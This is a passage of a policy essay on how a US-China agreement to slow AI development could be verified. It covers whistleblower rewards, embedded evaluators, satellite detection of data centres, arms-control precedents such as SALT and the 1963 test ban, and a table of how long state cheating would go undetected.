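Whistleblowers could reveal small experiments that satellites and sensors would not detect. Scher suggests copying the US securities regulator, which gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. A Chinese engineer would risk far more than a job, so Scher also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Even so, the US government might learn of a secret Chinese project later than the Chinese government would learn of an American one, because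 American employees can speak to journalists and resign in public.

Evaluators inside companies are the best way to check a speed limit. Amodei says they can check practices "at the level of nuts and bolts", according to The Indian Express, and Anthropic has begun working with some. As a precedent, American nuclear power stations have had full-time government inspectors since 1978. But Mowshowitz writes on thezvi that the labs haven't given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. American companies will be much more guarded with inspectors who might report to Beijing than with evaluators they chose themselves, and Chinese companies would have the same worry about Washington.

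An AI model could reduce this problem by checking a company's code and reporting only suspected violations to inspectors. But both governments would have to trust the model, and neither would want to rely on one the other had made.

### Missiles and underground tests

Amodei's precedent for a speed limit on AI self-improvement is the SALT agreements, under which the Americans and Soviets could count each other's launchers by satellite and had promised not to interfere with the monitoring. In The New Indian Express, Sinha prefers a comparison with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where they were hard to detect from a distance. He says a speed limit would require a way to measure the speed of self-improvement, which nobody has built.

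Sinha is right about the research itself, which is hidden like an underground test, but the large data centres that support it are easier to see, as missiles are. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* suggests that the US and China limit how many gigawatts of new data centres each builds. Satellites could check this quite well, because they become reliable at detecting data centres at 10 megawatts, a hundredth of a gigawatt.

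But limiting what satellites can count encourages progress in what they can't. After the 1972 SALT agreement capped launchers, the United States and the Soviet Union put more warheads on each missile. If governments capped the power data centers use, developers would put more effort into better chips and algorithms. The cap might still slow them down, since they need large computers to test their ideas.

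An agreement could also set dates for new models. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, a post on LessWrong, proposes spacing out new generations of frontier models, partly because anyone can see whether a company keeps to the schedule. But outsiders can see only when a model goes on sale, not when its developer started using it to build the next one, so the schedule, like Hassabis's release tests, would miss much of the danger.

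Scher's list includes a rough way to measure how fast each side's AI is improving. Inspectors could test each side's models regularly and investigate any improvement that the side's declared work couldn't explain. This would work only if developers let inspectors test their best models.

An AI agreement could follow the 1963 nuclear test ban treaty and prohibit only what each side can detect, such as very large training runs. That would be useful, but it might leave a lot of room for racing, just as the nuclear powers kept testing underground for decades after the treaty.

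### How long a cheat would need

Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty* dismisses a pacing deal with China as "unverifiable by its nature", arguing that satellites can't observe AI progress and that no inspectors could check companies in such a large authoritarian country. This is too sweeping, because satellites can see the biggest data centres and China already admits inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Whether Beijing would admit AI inspectors depends on politics rather than on the technology.

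The convention also shows that a strong right to inspect may go unused. Its members can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, which has no right to refuse. Scher notes that no member has ever demanded one.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an imaginary supporter of a pause says that the US and China could monitor each other's data centres less intrusively than countries have monitored nuclear programmes. That may be true of a rule about large training runs. It is much less likely to be true of a limit on the speed of AI development, because inspectors would need to read code, interview researchers and see what AI agents were doing.

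Checks can be useful without catching everything, as long as they catch serious cheating before it pays off. Suppose the United States has a six-month lead and both countries agree to pause. China secretly carries on at its normal speed, and the Americans find out after two months. They still have four months in which to respond before China catches up. The time changes with the type of agreement and the speed of the cheat:

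| Agreement and cheating | American lead after two months | Time left to respond |
|---|---|---|
| Both agree to pause, and China works at normal speed | 4 months | 4 months |
| Both agree to work at half speed, and China works at normal speed | 5 months | 10 months |
| Both agree to pause, and China works at double speed | 2 months | 1 month |

Under an agreement to develop AI at half speed, the country that complies still makes progress, so a country that cheats takes longer to gain a useful lead than it would under a full pause. That gives inspectors more time to detect the cheating, which partly makes up for a speed limit being harder to check than a pause. Research might run at double speed if AI took it over, and the agreement would matter most then.

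The table probably overstates how fast a secret Chinese project could advance. The project would have only part of China's chips, and it couldn't recruit openly. If it also relied on copying American models, it would have fewer new ones to copy during a pause. But the Americans would need enough evidence to act on and would have to be ready to restart development. A company could restart within weeks if it had kept its chips and staff, but not if it first had to build a data centre.

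China would have less time than the United States to detect cheating, because it starts behind. If it were six months behind when a pause began and the Americans cheated for two months, it would be eight months behind by the time it found out. A check that satisfied the United States might therefore not satisfy China, which would have reason to ask for faster or more intrusive checks. American labs are most likely to resist those.

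The Institute for Progress recommends that Washington use its talks with Beijing to prepare verification measures. Two of its researchers aren't sure slowing AI development would do more good than harm, but they warn that their preferred way of slowing it would be impossible without preparation (Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*). The two governments could begin with a trial at one ordinary data centre in each country, where inspectors would try to detect training that the hosts had deliberately hidden. Neither side would have to slow down, and both would learn how long detection takes.
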